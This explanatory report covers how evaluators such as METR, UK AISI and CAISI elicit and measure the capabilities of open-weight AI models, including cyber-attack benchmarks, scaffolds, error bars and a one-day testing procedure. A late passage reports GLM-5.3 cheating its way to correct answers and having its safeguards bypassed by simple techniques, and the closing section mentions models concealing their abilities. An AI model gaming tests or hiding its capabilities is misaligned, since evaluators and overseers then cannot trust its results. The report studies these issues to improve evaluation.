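METR encountered a similar bias. Its reviewers read many of the failed runs from an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures. The same exclusions raised GPT-5's estimate by a similar percentage, so they barely affected the comparison between the two models.

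The comparison would have been unfair if METR had left out the tasks for only one model. In the invented example, a rival might score 40 without anyone reading its failures. Comparing that 40 with the agent's 46 would favor the agent, because only its score reflects the evaluator's extra work. The evaluator can compare the raw scores, or sort and repair both models' failures by the same rules.

### Where the procedure falls short

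No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and scaffold. Evaluators who follow this procedure respond to failures visible in transcripts, so they may miss improvements that no particular failure points to. For example, an agent might work steadily through a task but run out of time, when a different scaffold would have let it split the work among several copies of itself. METR acknowledges that limitations like this can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities.

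Evaluators also put uneven effort into refining different scaffolds. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's default scaffold. The task sets weren't identical, and METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work. METR also tried a simple scaffold that automatically shortens the conversation as it grows. It did worse than the default too, partly because METR had spent much less time refining it.

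Developers can increase the imbalance. OpenAI gives outside evaluators specific advice on getting the most from its models, and it told METR that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Evaluators may get no such help with an open-weight model, and may run it in a scaffold they refined on other companies' models. If they recorded the hours spent and the number of set-ups tried for each model, readers could at least see the imbalance.

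Overfitting is hard to avoid because evaluators learn from every failure they read. A new test set keeps the first score free of overfitting, but it becomes a development set once evaluators read the transcripts and then improve the scaffold. They need new tasks for the next model, and METR's experience with Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to write enough difficult ones.

A deadline can end elicitation before the stopping rule is met. METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and to a later one on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the later version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. When METR ran out of time to test OpenAI's o1, the rate of potentially fixable failures was still high, and METR could not confidently say what the model was unable to do.

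An evaluator in that position can still publish a useful score by describing what remains undone. OpenAI recommends that a report state what the evaluation is meant to show, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. It also suggests giving the expected cost of each success when a model gets several attempts. If an agent succeeds once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $2, a success costs about $40, which an attacker might be willing to pay.

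### One computer and one day

The International Network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. The procedure below prioritizes reading answers and keeping a separate test set, because both use few resources and guard against large errors. It suits a model that fits on the tester's own machine.

1. Write down the question and a time to stop. Collect 40 tasks from real work with answers that are easy to check. Choose three at random for exploration and 12 for development, and put the other 25 away.
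2. Load the least compressed copy that runs at a usable speed, with the developer's chat template and sampling settings and a generous output limit. Run the three exploratory tasks and look at the raw output for stray symbols, missing endings or ignored instructions.
3. Run the 12 development tasks with a plain prompt. Read every answer, including the correct ones, and sort the failures into METR's three types.
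4. Repair the spurious failures, then try up to four changes one at a time, such as a clearer instruction, a worked example, a tool for running code or more reasoning. Keep a note of the changes that didn't help.
5. Freeze the set-up. Run the 25 test tasks once with the original plain set-up and once with the final one.
6. Read the test answers, repair only faults with a general fix, and rerun those tasks. Report the score before and after the repairs.

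This comes to at least 113 answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer and 94 tokens per second, the computer would need about three hours and 20 minutes, plus time for any reruns. At 12 tokens per second, it would need more than 26 hours, so the tester would have to use shorter tasks or fewer changes. If any time is left, the tester can use an older model they know well as the reference.

Twelve tasks are too few to rank five set-ups by score. The tester should keep a change if it removes a visible fault in the answers, and be wary of one that only raises the number of passes from six to seven.

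The result can still be wrong for several reasons. With 25 test tasks, the margin of error can be nearly 20 percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish a useful model from a hopeless one but can rarely show which of two good models is better. A compressed copy may also fail tasks that the original weights would pass. If the tasks aren't confidential, rerunning a few of the failures on the original weights through a reliable host can reveal this. Finally, the tester picks the tasks, repairs the faults and marks the answers, so their hopes for the model can influence all three. As a partial check, a colleague could mark ten answers without knowing which set-up produced them.

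During the day, the tester also does no fine-tuning, uses no elaborate scaffolds, and tries each task only a few times. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries would probably appear unable to do the task. If a model fails all 25 tasks, the tester can report that a day's work on one computer did not get it to succeed, and include the log of what they tried.

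## How public institutes and independent evaluators test open-weight models

Government institutes have far more staff and hardware than someone with one computer and one day, but their published tests of open-weight models have mostly involved little elicitation, and some ran on copies that the testers did not control. Much of this work comes from UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

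### Kimi K3 before the download

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released the weights after that, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the institutes can't have tested the public download.

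One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which asks a model to build the most powerful attack it can against each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model can earn up to 16 flags per vulnerability, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, and its score is the share of flags it captures. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%.

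Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The leading models did so on an average of 20. By the formula for a run of failures, Kimi K3's success rate in that set-up could still plausibly be up to 7%.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

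Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated network. This shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access, but the result is compatible with a true success rate from 2% to 40%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and was built with a path for the attacker to follow.

The institutes called the assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary because it used few benchmarks. They attributed the small number to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. Their overall cyber rating for the model is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

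Refusals probably don't explain the gap. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. But the published account omits the scaffold, reasoning effort and sampling settings, and it describes no attempt to improve Kimi K3's results. The 44-point gap is larger than the usual difference between two working scaffolds, though a badly connected scaffold can lower a model's score by even more. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind as the institutes ran it, but it does not set an upper limit on what users of the downloaded weights could achieve.

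### What the error bars cover

Two weeks before the joint assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than the joint assessment did. Neither document explains the difference. The highest score in the earlier report was 57.2%, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 76.2% average must involve other models, a different set-up or both.

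In its earlier report, CAISI gives standard errors of 0.9 to 1.1 points for the four models it tested on ExploitBench but does not show how it calculated them. They are about what the usual formula would give for 2,000 independent results (roughly 41 vulnerabilities × 16 flags × three runs).

If CAISI did use that formula, the error bars are probably too narrow. Results for flags on the same vulnerability are correlated, because a model that can't crash the program won't take control of it. Miller's correction for clustered questions would widen the error bars. All 41 vulnerabilities also come from one piece of software, so even with correct error bars, the results would be weak evidence about attacks on other kinds of software. These problems don't cast doubt on the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models, but they make the 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 less certain.

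### The UK institute's wider comparison

Also in July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

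UK AISI checked whether a larger token budget would change the result for the short tasks. With 50 million tokens per attempt and a fuller set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. They matched at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, too few to distinguish between similar models at that level.

The institute used third-party hosts and says it "didn't pursue specific elicitation or optimisations" for the open models. It expects that this made their maximum capability look slightly lower than it is, though the size of the effect is a judgement because the institute did not measure the elicitation gap. It also could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of the simulated attack. The model may have lacked the cybersecurity skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. Starting some runs from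 step 12 would help distinguish these explanations. A better scaffold would be more likely to fix a problem with long tasks than a lack of skill.

Runs with the same token limit can also differ greatly in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 97%, but the extra runs would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step. Ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% chance of success from zero.

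### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that the models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption, of which only performance concerns capability.

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first checked this setup for faults by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

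CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows seven of them; the other two are mathematics tests on which the models scored within a few points of each other.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
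| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used the same kind of statistical model as PromptEval, but with one ability level per AI model instead of one per template. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating was 800, with a margin of error of 28, and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

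A single ability level describes these results poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but was far behind it on the last three tests. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and giving more weight to science and mathematics would have shortened the lag. The cybersecurity score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

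DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The two estimates differ largely because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. Their results on the tests they share are similar, as the GPQA Diamond check shows. CAISI defends its choice by saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas a developer can decide what to report afterwards. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, since PortBench is CAISI's own private test.

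Leaked questions could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on PortBench and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are mostly secret. They can't easily explain the cybersecurity result, because CAISI describes that benchmark as public. A fault in tool calling could also explain the lower scores, since GPQA Diamond doesn't use tools, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold, which would be surprising if its tools had been badly broken. Most likely, the model was weaker on these kinds of work, at least in that scaffold.

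Some of CAISI's numbers are not comparable with those on public leaderboards. Its ARC-AGI-2 figure is the average over tasks, while the benchmark's owner combines the results differently. Its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Each attempt on that test had 500,000 "weighted" tokens, calculated as

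weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent that wrote 50,000 tokens, read 200,000 different tokens and received 5 million in total, including repeats of the conversation, would count as using 196,000 tokens. All the models had the same budget, which makes the comparison consistent but may penalise a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer. CAISI did not publish results at a higher limit, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores were still rising at the limit.

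CAISI's finding on cost had changed since 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model CAISI considered comparable in price and ability.

### A prompt worth five to ten percent

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 discloses more about the set-up. CAISI ran an 8-bit copy of the model instead of the 16-bit one, because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, which was also a check that the compression had done little harm. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai instructing the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

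That difference is large enough to change a ranking. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97.1%, so GLM-5.2 would have scored lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the prompt. It is unclear from the report whether the other models received the same prompt. An evaluator who had not read Z.ai's instructions would have recorded a lower score for GLM-5.2 and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

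CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same result using its own short tasks and copies of the model run by outside hosts. Because the institutes used different copies and tasks, a hosting fault probably does not explain the four-month gap. Both results could still be too low if neither institute elicited the model's full capabilities. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings but did not test versions modified to remove refusals, which people who download the weights can make.

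### METR's time horizons

METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in mid-2025 and described the set-up in *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models*. It accessed them all through OpenRouter and used Triframe, one of its own scaffolds, with small changes for each model. Every model attempted each of the 131 tasks eight times. The table shows the 50% time horizons of four open-weight models and two closed ones.

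| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 minutes | 2 to 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 minutes | 9 to 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 minutes | 14 to 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (closed) | 29 minutes | 13 to 58 |
| o3, April 2025 (closed) | 92 minutes | 46 to 169 |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. The ranking of the DeepSeek models is uncertain because the intervals are wide, and it also depends on the success rate required. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the original R1 had a slightly longer horizon than R1-0528.

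METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models, and says that another scaffold might work much better. Such unequal effort makes open models look further behind. METR also thought that Qwen2.5-72B might benefit from more than its 2 million tokens per run, but the hosting service was too unreliable to test this.

For open-weight models, METR now looks for a host that runs the model stably and correctly and, because many of METR's tasks are private, keeps no data. CAISI avoids this search by running the weights itself.

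METR added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to its results in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* put Kimi's time horizon at 58 minutes, close to the 54 minutes METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about eight months older. METR's log to May 2026 lists no later open-weight model, so its results can't show how far behind current ones are.

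Extra attempts might have narrowed the gap. *louismegatron's Shortform* calculates from METR's data that Chinese open-weight models could match the leading US models of the time, at lower cost, by trying each task twice. The calculation uses the pass@k formula for independent attempts, which overstates the benefit when applied to an average success rate across tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall score from 50% to 58%, while the formula predicts 75%.

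### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's estimate

By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Such an index can estimate how far a model lags, but weaknesses in the underlying tests can distort the estimate. If better elicitation would raise the open model's scores more than the closed models', the true lag is shorter.

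The lag is also weak evidence of what the model can do in practice, because a model's position on an index cannot rule out a particular ability. Later in October, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

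Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. About two months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. The GLM-5.3 results show that this failure did not reflect a lasting limit on open-weight models in general.

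High scores also need checking, because a model can reach correct answers by breaking its instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the evaluator Irregular saw GLM-5.3 do this. In separate tests, Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks.

### The set-ups side by side

| Evaluation | Copy tested | Scaffold and limits | Attempts | Elicitation reported |
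|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | Not the public download | Scaffold not named; 100 million tokens on the network | 10 on the network | None |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, UK AISI | Third-party hosts | Scaffold not named; 2.5 million tokens per short task, 100 million on the network | 5 per short task, 10 on the network | None specific to the open models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | Own servers | ReAct, a simple tool-using loop; 0.5 or 1 million weighted tokens | Not stated | Developer's settings |
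| GLM-5.2, CAISI | Own servers, 8-bit | ReAct; 0.5 or 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages on ExploitBench | Not stated | Developer's settings and mathematics prompt |
| DeepSeek and Qwen, METR | Hosts reached through OpenRouter | Triframe; 2 or 8 million tokens | 8 per task | About one workday per model |

CAISI's two evaluations are the easiest to interpret as measurements of the released weights, because CAISI ran those weights itself and checked its installation against known scores. METR was the most specific about how much elicitation it did. None of the five evaluations reports fine-tuning a model, which OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, so none provides an upper bound on what a skilled user could get from the weights.

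### What European rules ask of developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to elicit and evaluate their models' capabilities using state-of-the-art methods. This requirement still applies if the developer releases the weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific but voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to minimise the risk that a test under-elicits a model's abilities or that the model conceals them. The code suggests methods including better prompts, scaffolds, tools, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. The developers' elicitation should at least match what the relevant malicious users could do, and should reflect the tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use with the model. Malicious users may be able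 to fine-tune an open-weight model, so a developer that relied only on tests like the five in the table would probably fall short of the code.
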